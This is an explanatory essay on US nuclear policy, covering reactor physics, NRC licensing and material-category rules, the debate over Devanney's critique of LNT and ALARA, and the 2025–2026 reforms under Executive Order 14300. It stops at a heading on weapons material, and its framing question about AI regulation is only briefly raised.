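# Deregulating nuclear power while controlling weapons material: what separates the two positions, and whether the line carries over to AI

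## Reactors, bomb material and the rules that govern each

The two-part position in nuclear policy is the view that the United States should cut back the licensing of civilian power reactors while keeping strict controls on nuclear weapons and the material that goes into them. Its supporters, many of them writers who favour deregulation and faster technological progress, argue that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors and civilian holders of nuclear material, has made nuclear power slow and expensive to build. They accept that governments should decide who may hold plutonium. Because both halves of the position concern one technology and, to a large extent, one body of law, supporters need to identify a feature of bomb material that justifies requiring permission in advance and that power stations lack or have to a much smaller degree.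 A similar proposal for AI would leave most uses free and restrict only a few capabilities that could help someone cause mass casualties. Whether the nuclear case offers a model for AI depends on what that feature is.

### Fission, enrichment and plutonium

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually breaks into two lighter nuclei, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. If on average one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the chain reaction sustains itself. Reactor operators keep the average at one so that the fuel gives off steady heat, which makes steam for a turbine. A weapon is designed to keep the average well above one for about a millionth of a second.

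Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, today mostly in fast-spinning centrifuges. Commercial reactors have historically used fuel enriched to at most 5%, according to the NRC's *Safety of New Fuels*, which defines high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) as uranium enriched to above 5% and below 20%. Many new reactor designs need HALEU. Several gas-cooled, liquid-metal and molten-salt designs require enrichment of either 6% or 19.75%, according to Power Magazine's *In First, NRC Approves Nuclear Fuel Fabrication Enriched up to 8%*. Uranium enriched to 20% or more is called highly enriched uranium. It fuels research reactors and US Navy vessels, and bomb makers prefer it enriched to about 90%.

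Plutonium barely exists in nature, but every reactor that contains uranium-238 makes it. When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays within hours to neptunium-239 and then, over several days, to plutonium-239. Plutonium-239 splits about as readily as uranium-235, so some of it is used up in the reactor. The remaining plutonium makes up about 1% of the weight of ordinary used fuel. To use it in a weapon, someone must first separate it chemically from the rest of the fuel, which is called reprocessing. Until then, it is mixed with waste products whose radiation would kill anyone who tried to steal it without shielding. Arms-control specialists use "fissile material" to mean substances that can sustain a fast chain reaction, chiefly highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium.

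A power reactor cannot explode like a bomb. A bomb's chain reaction runs on fast neutrons, fresh from fission, in a compact lump of metal. Each generation of neutrons follows the last in about a hundredth of a microsecond, so most of the energy comes out before the lump flies apart. No quantity of ordinary reactor fuel can sustain such a reaction, because at 5% enrichment the uranium-238 slows or absorbs too many of the fast neutrons. Conventional reactors therefore need water, or another light substance, to slow the neutrons to speeds at which uranium-235 absorbs them far more easily. Each generation then takes thousands of times longer, and in a water-cooled design a surge of power boils the water, which weakens the reaction. Reactors that run on HALEU or plutonium lack some of these protections, but their fuel is spread out among coolant and steel, and a runaway reaction would push it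 apart after releasing a tiny fraction of a bomb's energy.

Reactor accidents do a different kind of damage from bombs. At Fukushima in 2011 and Chernobyl in 1986, the harm came from the spread of radioactive material and the evacuations that followed. Fukushima's chain reactions had already stopped when leftover heat melted the fuel and hydrogen gas blew the buildings open. Chernobyl's design lacked the stabilising effect of boiling water, and a power surge burst the core and scattered its contents across Europe.

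### Safety, security and safeguards

Specialists divide the protective work at a nuclear site into safety, security and safeguards. Safety means preventing accidents, for instance with backup pumps that keep water on the core after a shutdown. Security means preventing theft and sabotage, and the NRC's *Security & Safeguards of New Fuels* lists measures such as fences, patrols, guard towers and training drills. Safeguards means accounting for material and verifying its peaceful use, as when a fuel company keeps a chain of custody to check that nothing has gone missing between two sites.

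The NRC counts guards and fences as part of safeguards, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses the word for checking that governments keep their promises of peaceful use. The IAEA's narrower sense is more useful here because it separates measures according to whom they have to stop. A pump can fail without anyone intending harm. Guards protect against outsiders and disloyal staff, while an international inspector has to check a government that owns the plant, employs the guards and writes the accounts.

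### The rules, from the reactor to the border

US nuclear regulations sit mostly in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR), in numbered Parts.

| Activity | Rule | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Building and running a reactor | Parts 50, 52 and 53 | NRC |
| Holding or processing plutonium or enriched uranium | Part 70 | NRC |
| Guarding plants and material | Part 73 | NRC |
| Accounting for material | Part 74 | NRC |
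| Exporting reactors, equipment and material | Part 110 | NRC |
| Sharing nuclear technology and know-how abroad | Part 810 | Energy Department |
| Setting the terms of nuclear trade with a country | "123 agreement" | President, with review by Congress |
| Verifying peaceful use in other countries | Non-Proliferation Treaty and safeguards agreements | IAEA |

Part 50, the oldest route to a reactor licence, has two steps. In *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court read the statute to mean that a company first obtains a construction permit and builds the plant, then applies for an operating licence, which the regulator may grant only after finding that the plant will adequately protect the public. Part 52 allows a single combined licence and lets the regulator certify a standard design once for many sites. Part 53, which the NRC (2026) issued as a final rule on 30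 March 2026, is a voluntary alternative to both. The NRC explained that the older rules were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other types had to seek exemptions. Campbell (2026) notes in *Navigating Nuclear* that Part 53 gives numerical estimates of accident risk a central role and omits the term ALARA, the rule that radiation doses be "as low as reasonably achievable".

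A company that makes fuel needs a material licence under Part 70 even if it never runs a reactor. In February 2026, the NRC licensed TRISO-X, a subsidiary of the reactor developer X-energy, to make HALEU fuel in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for 40 years, as Power Magazine's *TRISO-X Secures First-Ever NRC Category II License* reported. Part 73 requires licensees to defend against two defined threats, sabotage that would release radiation and the theft or diversion of material. Part 74 covers material accounting, and its general reporting and record-keeping duties begin at one gram of plutonium, uranium-233 or contained uranium-235, according to the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations.

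The NRC licenses exports of reactors, major components and fuel under Part 110, while the Energy Department controls exports of designs, training and technical help under Part 810. The department keeps a list of countries to which American firms may send most such assistance without a specific permit, and it added Thailand in May 2026, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. Before American companies can export a reactor or its fuel, the United States and the receiving country normally need an agreement under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The receiving country promises to use what it receives for peaceful purposes, accept IAEA safeguards and guard the material. It also needs American consent before it enriches or reprocesses material supplied under the agreement.

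The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, underlies these bilateral terms. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons, keeps a right to peaceful nuclear energy and must accept IAEA safeguards on all its civilian nuclear material. Governments declare what they hold. Inspectors then compare the declarations with plant records, weigh and sample material, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. Since 1997 many states have also accepted an "additional protocol", which gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared activities.

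The treaty does not require the United States, as a nuclear-weapon state, to accept those inspections at home, although the country has volunteered civilian sites for them. Because the United States already has nuclear weapons, its controls on power companies' nuclear material serve mainly to keep that material from thieves and terrorists. Efforts to stop new states from getting nuclear weapons rely instead on export controls, treaties and inspections abroad.

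### Three categories of material

US law calls plutonium and enriched uranium "special nuclear material". The NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM* classifies this material by its potential for use in a "clandestine fissile explosive", directly or after further processing. The weights used to categorize uranium count only its uranium-235.

| Material | Category I (most sensitive) | Category II | Category III |
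|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, below Category I | From about 15 g, below Category II |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg, below Category I | More than 15 g, below Category II |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 10% or more but less than 20% | Never | 10 kg or more | More than 1 kg, below 10 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched above natural but below 10% | Never | Never | 10 kg or more |

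eCFR's *§ 70.4 Definitions* (2026) gives a formula for licensees that hold a mix of materials. The licensee adds the grams of uranium-235 (in uranium enriched to 20% or more) to 2.5 times the combined grams of plutonium and uranium-233, and a total of 5,000 or more means Category I. For example, a site with 3 kg of such uranium-235 and 1 kg of plutonium has a total of 3,000 plus 2,500, or 5,500, which puts it in Category I even though neither holding would do so alone.

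A material's category depends less on its quantity than on its type. The fresh fuel for one large conventional reactor contains a few tonnes of uranium-235 and is in Category III, while 2 kg of plutonium metal is in Category I. Category I, which requires the strictest domestic protection, also starts below the amounts the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a first weapon (8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium).

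HALEU fits these categories poorly. About 51 kg of uranium enriched to 19.75% contains 10 kg of uranium-235, enough for Category II, but no amount of HALEU reaches Category I. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* criticises that gap, citing national laboratory reports according to which the direct use of HALEU in a weapon is "impractical but not impossible". Category II has also had little attention. According to GAIN (2021), an Energy Department initiative for reactor developers, the NRC last updated its protection rules for Category II material in 1979 and cancelled a planned revision in 2018. The TRISO-X plant is the first commercial fuel factory the NRC has licensed for Category II material.

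### One agency, two aims

In 1946 Congress made atomic energy a government monopoly under a new Atomic Energy Commission. President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953 offered to share civilian technology under international supervision, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies run reactors if they obtained a licence. In 1964 Congress also let companies own special nuclear material, but notes in govinfo's *Title 42*, the official text of the statute, show that it added a clause preserving every existing power to regulate that material. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Licensing went to the NRC. Weapons production went to a separate body whose functions later passed to the Energy Department, so the NRC has never run the American arsenal.

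Two phrases from the 1954 Act, "common defense and security" and "the health and safety of the public", still govern the NRC's work. U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (2024), the compiled law as amended, opens by directing atomic energy towards the general welfare, subject to the "paramount objective" of contributing to the common defence and security. This declaration shows that the lawmakers saw two aims and did not weigh them equally. It is not an early statement of the two-part position, because in 1954 the paramount objective included building American weapons as well as keeping them from others.

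A security concern or a safety concern is enough to block a licence. The statute, in OpenJurist's copy, forbids a commercial reactor licence that would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety. The NRC applies nearly the same two tests to material licences under Part 70. The rules for storing used fuel, published in the eCFR, list the two as separate numbered conditions.

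Courts have given the security phrase a fairly definite meaning. In *Paul Siegel v. Atomic Energy Comm'n & United States of Am.* (1968), a citizen wanted the licensing board for a Florida plant to consider protection against enemy attack. According to the opinion published by Justia, the board refused to consider it, and the court upheld the permits. A federal appeals court, quoting the case in 2009, tied Congress's concern to matters such as safeguarding special nuclear material, keeping applicants free of foreign control and protecting secret data. On that reading, the second aim is mostly about the material and knowledge that could lead to a weapon and has little to do with how well a reactor's pumps work.

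Protecting public health and securing bomb material can still fall to the same guards. At a conventional power station, guards mostly prevent sabotage that could endanger the public, while at a plant with Category I material they must also protect material that could be used in a bomb. New reactor designs may increase this overlap. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that tracking material is harder in molten-salt and pebble-bed reactors, where the fuel circulates as a liquid or as thousands of small spheres, than in reactors with fixed solid fuel. *Regulatory Considerations for Domestic Reprocessing Facility Physical Security* (2025) adds that some developers may reprocess fuel beside their reactors, and that these sites would probably hold Category I quantities in normal operation.

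A critic of the NRC therefore has to say which of its jobs they mean. A call for faster construction permits concerns Parts 50, 52 and 53. Someone who wants to abolish the agency is also proposing, perhaps unintentionally, to remove the civilian regulator of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, unless another body takes over Parts 70, 73, 74 and 110. The distinction matters in 2026 because Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, requires the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists changes to reactor licensing alongside changes to material licences, physical protection and exports. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) puts the final security rule in January 2027 and the final rules on materials and reactor licensing in February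 2027.

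## The case against reactor licensing and the replies to it

Jack Devanney, whose company ThorCon is developing a molten-salt reactor for Indonesia, makes one of the fullest cases against the NRC in his book *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*. He argues that nuclear electricity is expensive because regulators based their rules on a mistaken view of radiation. Crawford (2021), who blogs about technological progress at The Roots of Progress, summarised the book at length.

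### From radiation to the price of electricity

Devanney starts with construction costs. By his figures, a plant that costs about $2.50 per watt of capacity can sell electricity for 3.5 to 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 5 cents for coal. American plants have cost two to three times as much to build. He argues that the technology doesn't have to cost this much, because American costs fell through the 1950s and 1960s as builders gained experience and began rising only around 1970, and South Korea could still build for about $2.50 per watt in 2013.

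Devanney blames the linear no-threshold model (LNT), under which cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, with no safe level. It also adds up doses over a lifetime, so a given total carries the same risk whether it arrives in a minute or over thirty years. He objects that cells repair broken DNA, and that repair goes badly wrong mainly when breaks come too fast. Radiotherapists rely on this when they spread a treatment over many days. He cites Albert Stevens, whom researchers injected with plutonium after doctors had wrongly diagnosed terminal cancer. Stevens absorbed about 64 sieverts (a measure of dose weighted for biological harm) over more than twenty years and died of heart failure at 79. A tenth of that dose, received all at once, would have killed him. His survival is good evidence that the rate of exposure matters for acute injury, but no one can detect a cancer risk of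 a few per cent from a single case.

Under ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), operators are expected to reduce doses even below the legal limits. This follows from the linear no-threshold model (LNT), because if every dose does some harm, a cheap reduction is always worth making. Devanney objects to the word "reasonably". He argues that regulators treat a precaution as reasonable as long as nuclear power costs about the same as its competitors. On his account, a cheaper design lets them demand more protection until the saving is gone, so nuclear power can never undercut coal or gas.

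His examples come from the 1970s. A plant that needed 670,000 yards of cable in 1973 needed 1,267,000 by 1978, partly because regulators forbade multiplexing, which lets many signals share a wire. Regulators also applied new rules to plants already under construction. At Sequoyah in Tennessee, government auditors counted 23 changes that made builders tear out and rebuild a component or add a new one. The plant opened in 1981, eight years late, and cost $1.7 billion instead of the planned $300 million. Consumer prices roughly doubled over those eight years, so inflation explains part of the gap.

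Devanney thinks NRC staff have the wrong incentives, and he does not accuse them of hostility to nuclear power. The public blames a regulator for an accident and gives it no credit for the electricity from a new plant, so delay is the safe choice for the regulator. Applicants also pay for review by the hour, at close to $300 when Crawford wrote, which Devanney believes rewards the agency for taking longer.

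Devanney partly blames the industry for promising that serious accidents would practically never happen. He expects about one for every 3,000 years of reactor operation, which would mean an accident every few years if nuclear power supplied most of the world's electricity. He considers that tolerable, as people tolerate air crashes, because he believes the radiation released would hurt few people. He does not claim that lighter rules would prevent every accident, so his case for cheaper reactors depends on his view that low doses of radiation do little harm.

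To address these problems, he would replace LNT with an S-shaped curve on which small doses carry some risk, but orders of magnitude less than LNT implies. He would also replace ALARA with fixed limits. Developers could build test reactors without a prior licence, while a regulator monitored the reactors and could shut them down. A tax on nuclear electricity would fund the NRC, so that the agency had a stake in the industry's growth.

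Crawford calls the arguments compelling but repeatedly attributes them to Devanney. He warns that Devanney sometimes draws different conclusions from the radiation studies than the researchers who ran them. He says he does not know enough to evaluate the book fully, and he wishes it explained more clearly how capital, fuel and financing each contribute to the price. He notes that the book does not address weapons proliferation.

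### One millisievert each for 10,000 people

A hypothetical release that gives 10,000 people one millisievert each illustrates the dispute over LNT. That dose is about a third of what an average American receives from natural sources in a year. Radiation-protection bodies commonly assume a fatal cancer risk of about 5% per sievert.

10,000 people × 0.001 sievert = 10 person-sieverts

10 person-sieverts × 0.05 deaths per sievert = 0.5 expected deaths

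Roughly 2,000 of those people will die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect the extra half a death. Devanney would say that the effect probably does not exist, because cells can repair damage that arrives so slowly. On his S-shaped curve, the expected number of extra deaths might be 0.005 or less. Someone who accepts LNT would answer that each person has taken on a real risk of one in 20,000, and that failing to detect an effect this small is no evidence against it. Many people who accept LNT still object to predicting deaths by adding tiny doses over huge populations. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, which drafts the standards most countries follow, advises against it.

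Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, reports that the NRC offers $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost for avoiding exposure. A sievert is 100 rem, so the 10 person-sieverts in the calculation equal 1,000 person-rem. An operator could therefore justify spending up to $5.2 million to prevent them. That is $10.4 million per expected death avoided, within the range American agencies use to value a life saved. If the true risk is a hundred times smaller, the same reasoning justifies only $52,000.

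The largest study of nuclear workers gives little support to Devanney's argument. INWORKS follows 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States, whose employers recorded their doses with personal monitors. In the BMJ in 2023, David Richardson and colleagues compared death rates among workers with different cumulative doses. Deaths from solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood and lymph) rose by 52% per gray, with a 90% confidence interval of 27% to 77%. For the gamma rays that account for most of the exposure, a gray is about the same as a sievert, so a career dose of 20 milligrays would raise that death rate by about 1%. The association also appeared among workers with less than 100 milligrays. A crude conversion gives a risk somewhat higher than the standard 5% per sievert. The study had no direct records of smoking, the obvious alternative explanation, but leaving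 out lung cancer changed the result only modestly.

Devanney's side can cite Kerala in southern India, where thorium-rich sand exposes some villagers to several times the usual background radiation. Raghu Ram Nair and colleagues followed 69,958 residents for about ten years and reported in 2009 that cancer did not increase with dose. Their central estimate of the added risk was slightly below zero, but the interval around it extended to an increase of 46% per gray, which overlaps with the INWORKS range. Both studies can be right if the risk is modest, and neither has enough cases to measure the effect of one millisievert.

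The NRC reconsidered LNT under direct presidential pressure to abandon it, but concluded in July 2026 that LNT "continues to be the most appropriate model", as Zhang reports. The agency accepted that biologists had found mechanisms that complicate a straight-line relationship between dose and risk, but said no alternative had enough scientific support to base regulations on.

### Deaths from nuclear power and from its rivals

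Devanney's broader claim, that nuclear power is safe compared with what it replaces, does not require LNT to be wrong. Hannah Ritchie of the research site Our World in Data compiled deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, about what 150,000 Europeans use in a year. Her figures are about 25 deaths for coal, 18 for oil, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear, which is close to the figures for wind and solar. The nuclear figure includes deaths from Chernobyl and those that followed the evacuation around Fukushima.

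It leaves out most of the later cancer deaths that LNT predicts from Chernobyl. The World Health Organization has projected up to 9,000 such deaths in the most contaminated parts of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. Nuclear plants had generated roughly 97,000 terawatt-hours worldwide by 2021, so these deaths would add about 0.09 per terawatt-hour, and nuclear power would still be more than twenty times safer than gas. Rules that cause a utility to burn coal instead of building a reactor can therefore lead to more deaths, even if every millisievert does the harm that LNT predicts.

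The comparison is weaker evidence for cutting any particular rule. Most of the plants in the record operated under the kind of regulation that Devanney wants to reduce, and the figures cannot show how many accidents that regulation prevented. They are also averages, so a regulator deciding whether to require a backup pump cannot use them to determine how much safety that pump adds.

Fukushima supports both sides. Crawford, following Devanney, says that radiation killed nobody there and that the only deaths came from an unnecessary evacuation of 160,000 people. In 2018 the Japanese government did attribute one worker's fatal lung cancer to radiation, but the evacuation was far deadlier. An exaggerated fear of low doses can kill people. But officials in March 2011 did not know how much more radiation the damaged reactors would release, so an evacuation that looks excessive in hindsight may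 have been a sensible precaution.

### Why reactors became expensive

The history of ALARA only partly fits Devanney's account of costs. The rule concerns radiation doses to workers and the public, mostly in normal operation. The cabling at his 1970s plant had more to do with fires and equipment failures, and the rebuilding at Sequoyah came from changing design requirements. Under the NRC's definition of ALARA, operators must also weigh the cost of an improvement against its benefit to public health, which is a different test from whether nuclear power can still compete with coal. Practice may have moved away from that definition. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, complains that operators often minimise doses when they ought to balance costs and benefits.

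The NRC estimates that its proposed rule removing ALARA, which also makes several other changes, would benefit industry by about $9.5 million a year. If all of that went to the country's 90 or so power reactors, each would save about $100,000 a year, which is tiny compared with the billions it costs to build one. The estimate leaves out effects that the agency could not quantify. According to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026), NRC chairman Ho Nieh expects existing plants to change little and designers of new reactors to gain more, because they have had to guess how much shielding the agency would consider reasonable. Even so, if ALARA had kept nuclear power from ever undercutting its rivals, removing it should be worth far more than the NRC's estimate.

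The argument about hourly fees is weaker still. Congress sets the NRC's budget and requires the agency to recover most of it from the companies it regulates, so extra hours on one application mostly change who pays. The ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up licensing, also roughly halved the hourly rate for applicants with advanced designs. The argument that the NRC gets no credit for new plants is stronger, and the same law required the NRC to say in its mission statement that it should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

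International comparisons support Devanney's claim that reactors need not become more expensive. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, 2016) compiles costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, more than half of all those ever built. It uses "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if each plant were built in one night. Costs rose by about 23% a year for American reactors started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They rose much more slowly in France and fell in South Korea. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues objected in 2017 that overnight costs hide the cost of delays and that nobody had independently audited the South Korean figures. The 2016 study shows when and where costs rose, but does not measure how much safety rules contributed.

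In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to measure what made American nuclear plants more expensive to build. They divided the cost of plants into components and traced the change in each to causes such as wages, quantities of material and the speed of work on site. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering and supervising labour. They linked roughly 30% of the rise to safety requirements. Labour productivity at recent plants was up to 13 times lower than the industry had expected. Later plants of the same design also cost more than the first, whereas a learning curve would have made them cheaper.

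How far this counts against Devanney depends on why the supervisors and engineers were there. The share of the increase due to regulation is well above 30% if they were filling in inspection records for the NRC, but not if they were waiting for drawings or redoing bad work. The study cannot fully separate these causes, although it makes it hard to blame safety rules for nearly all of the increase.

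The two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia show how project management can delay a plant and raise its cost. The NRC licensed them in February 2012, and they entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion. Most of the overrun came after the NRC had licensed them. Builders had started with unfinished designs, and the main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. Critics of the NRC can fairly reply that a combined licence makes it harder to alter a design during construction, which turns small errors into long delays.

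Interest makes any delay more expensive. If a company spends $6 billion in equal yearly instalments and borrows at 8%, interest adds about $1 billion if the plant takes five years to build and about $2.7 billion if it takes ten. A delay of the same length adds the same interest whether a slow regulator or a careless contractor causes it, so high financing costs could result from either.

Cheap natural gas explains many of the closures of plants that already had licences. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* reports that a dozen American reactors shut in recent years as the industry struggled to compete with gas, including Unit 1 at Three Mile Island. Joe Dominguez, whose company Constellation is preparing to restart that unit, nevertheless called regulatory delay the industry's biggest problem. Both claims can be true, because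 licensing can discourage new plants even if competition from gas is closing old ones.

Licensing had also begun to speed up before most of the current reforms took effect. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that supports new reactors, reports that the NRC planned to spend 27 months reviewing a construction permit for TerraPower and finished in 18. The group credits disciplined project management and clear communication. This suggests the agency could remove a good part of the delay without changing its safety standards, though applicants would still have to pay to meet them.

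### Executive Order 14300

President Trump adopted much of the critics' diagnosis in Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025. The order describes LNT and ALARA as lacking "sound scientific basis" and criticizes them for making nuclear plants guard against radiation below natural levels. A defender of LNT would answer that a plant's emissions add to the natural dose. The order aims to expand American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. It requires the NRC to set fixed deadlines for licensing decisions, including 18 months for an application to build and operate a reactor. The NRC had nine months to propose its revised rules and until 23 November 2026 to finish them.

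The order is only partly responsible for Part 53, the new optional licensing route, because a 2019 law required the rule by the end of 2027 (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). The order did influence the text. Campbell notes that the draft would have required a programme to keep public doses from a plant's emissions as low as reasonably achievable, while the final version requires only a programme to control emissions and monitor the environment.

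Devanney distrusts the numerical risk estimates that Part 53 relies on. Analysts produce them by listing the ways a reactor could fail and estimating the chance of each. He says that different teams reach answers orders of magnitude apart, and that no analyst would have thought to include the workman who set fire to the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 while checking a seal with a candle.

The NRC's proposal on radiation, published in July 2026, keeps the annual limit for workers at 5 rem, or 50 millisieverts, and replaces ALARA with requirements that depend on the expected dose. Above 0.1 rem a year, employers must train workers in radiation protection, and above 0.5 rem they must also monitor each worker's dose. Below the 5-rem limit, employers could argue that further protection costs too much, using a figure such as the $5,200 per person-rem in the earlier example.

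The proposal accepts Devanney's remedy but rejects his science. If LNT is right, each year of exposure at the full 50-millisievert limit adds about a one in 400 risk of fatal cancer for a worker, so reductions below the limit still have value. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reports the NRC's assurance that its limits are well below levels associated with health effects. That assurance is hard to reconcile with LNT, under which every dose carries some risk. The better argument for the change is practical. Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, quotes the health physicist Emily Caffrey, who considers ALARA a fair idea but says it led companies to take ever stricter precautions because nobody could agree on what was reasonable.

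Nieh, in *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, says that the NRC is not lowering the bar for safety and that dose limits will stay where they are. This is mostly true, but the proposal would let some workers exceed certain annual limits if their total over several years stays within a limit, and would allow case-by-case exceptions to the public limit. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) also lists higher thresholds for radioactive emissions among the changes. The NRC did not go as far as Idaho National Laboratory, which had recommended higher dose limits in July 2025.

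A separate 553-page proposal would rewrite reactor licensing from early design to decommissioning. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul, Bundling Decades of Modernization Into One*, describes it as possibly the most consequential in a generation. During construction, the NRC would focus its oversight on the systems that matter most for safety. Applicants could start some early site work under a general licence once the agency had accepted their application for review. Operators could renew a licence for 40 years at a time instead of 20, and might eventually run a plant for a century. Developers of unusual designs would need fewer exemptions.

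In March 2026, NRC officials said they were on course to meet the November deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). Under an earlier schedule, the NRC planned to issue the final radiation rule on the day of the deadline. The agency then postponed the proposed rule several times, and by September it planned to finish the rule in February 2027. The table shows the main reactor rules, with planned dates from the September schedule that Nuclear Innovation Alliance compiled.

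| Rule | Main change | Status at the deadline of 23 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Part 53 | Optional licensing route for new designs | Final in March 2026 |
| Mandatory hearings | More flexible procedure | Final in April 2026 |
| Designs authorised by the Energy Department or the military | Applicants may reuse test data and analysis | Final in October 2026 |
| Contested hearings | Time limits of 6, 12 or 18 months | Final, applying from 3 December 2026 |
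| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Fewer reviews by independent experts | Published, due to take effect on 1 February 2027 |
| Microreactors | Separate licensing requirements | Proposed, final rule planned for 26 January 2027 |
| Environmental review | Narrower reviews | Proposed, final rule planned for 8 February 2027 |
| Radiation protection | ALARA removed, LNT and main dose limits kept | Proposed, final rule planned for 17 February 2027 |
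| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | Broad revision, including longer renewals | Proposed, final rule planned for 26 February 2027 |

The NRC had also finished rules on fees, foreign ownership and requests for information, so by December 2026 it had mainly changed its procedures. The proposals most relevant to Devanney's argument were not due to become final until the new year, and any effect on reactor construction costs will take much longer to appear.

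The rule on previously authorised designs comes closest to his wish to replace models with tests. It lets a developer applying for a commercial licence use results from a demonstration reactor built under the Energy Department or the military. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* lists the Heritage Foundation and two reactor companies, Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, among the rule's supporters. Opponents feared that classified data would keep outsiders from checking the evidence. In response, the NRC added a passage confirming that applicants must still meet every existing safety requirement.

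### Independence, staff and outside scrutiny

Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety work at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, warned when Trump signed the May 2025 orders that compromising the NRC's independence would make a serious accident more likely. He also doubts that new designs justify lighter regulation. In his 2021 report *"Advanced" Isn't Always Better*, he argued that many of them are no safer than conventional reactors, and that the NRC should decide whether to require full-scale prototype tests before licensing commercial plants. Devanney also wants prototypes, but he and Lyman disagree about whether a developer should need permission to build one and how much protection the public needs during the tests.

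Lyman's colleague Chanese Forté rejects the radiation proposal, arguing that neither science nor experience justifies changing how the NRC uses LNT or ALARA. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), written on behalf of former Environmental Protection Agency staff, calls the changes "deeply flawed" and asks the NRC to redo or abandon them. Some supporters of nuclear power also have doubts. McGuire, writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, welcomes the decision to keep LNT but has concerns about other parts of the proposal.

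Another concern is the NRC's independence. The White House historically did not review the rules of independent agencies, but a February 2025 executive order requires the NRC to submit its rules for review, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker for Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026). In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners, before his term ended. Supporters of these changes can reply that elected officials should answer for what regulators do. But the White House has also set a target of quadrupling nuclear capacity, which revives the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict between promoting nuclear power and regulating it.

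Congress established the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, in 1957. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the NRC will no longer have to send the panel applications for licence renewal, and that the panel will stop its regular reviews of the agency's safety research. The NRC says the experts should concentrate on new and important safety questions. But together with the licensing proposal, the change means that an old plant could get another 40 years without the panel having to review it. Significant objections submitted by 17 December 2026 could stop the rule from taking effect.

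Public comment has already led the NRC to drop two proposed changes to contested hearings, in which opponents challenge an application. One would have restricted representation by people who are not lawyers, and the other would have made opponents argue the substance of a complaint before the agency decided whether to hear it. Hearings will now start while staff are still reviewing the application, rather than afterward. The NRC's general counsel expects the hearings to end no later than the technical review, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026).

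The speed of a decision therefore depends mostly on the technical staff, and the NRC is losing them faster than usual. At a congressional hearing in May 2026, Commissioner Bradley Crowell said that the most senior and experienced people had left and that interns and fellows would replace them. The White House budget for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. In November the House passed a bill that would let the agency pay certain career staff more (Keith 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*). Devanney's critics and his allies both have reason to want experienced reviewers, since an inexperienced reviewer with an 18-month deadline may miss a real hazard or spend months on a trivial one.

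## What critics of reactor licensing say about weapons and bomb material

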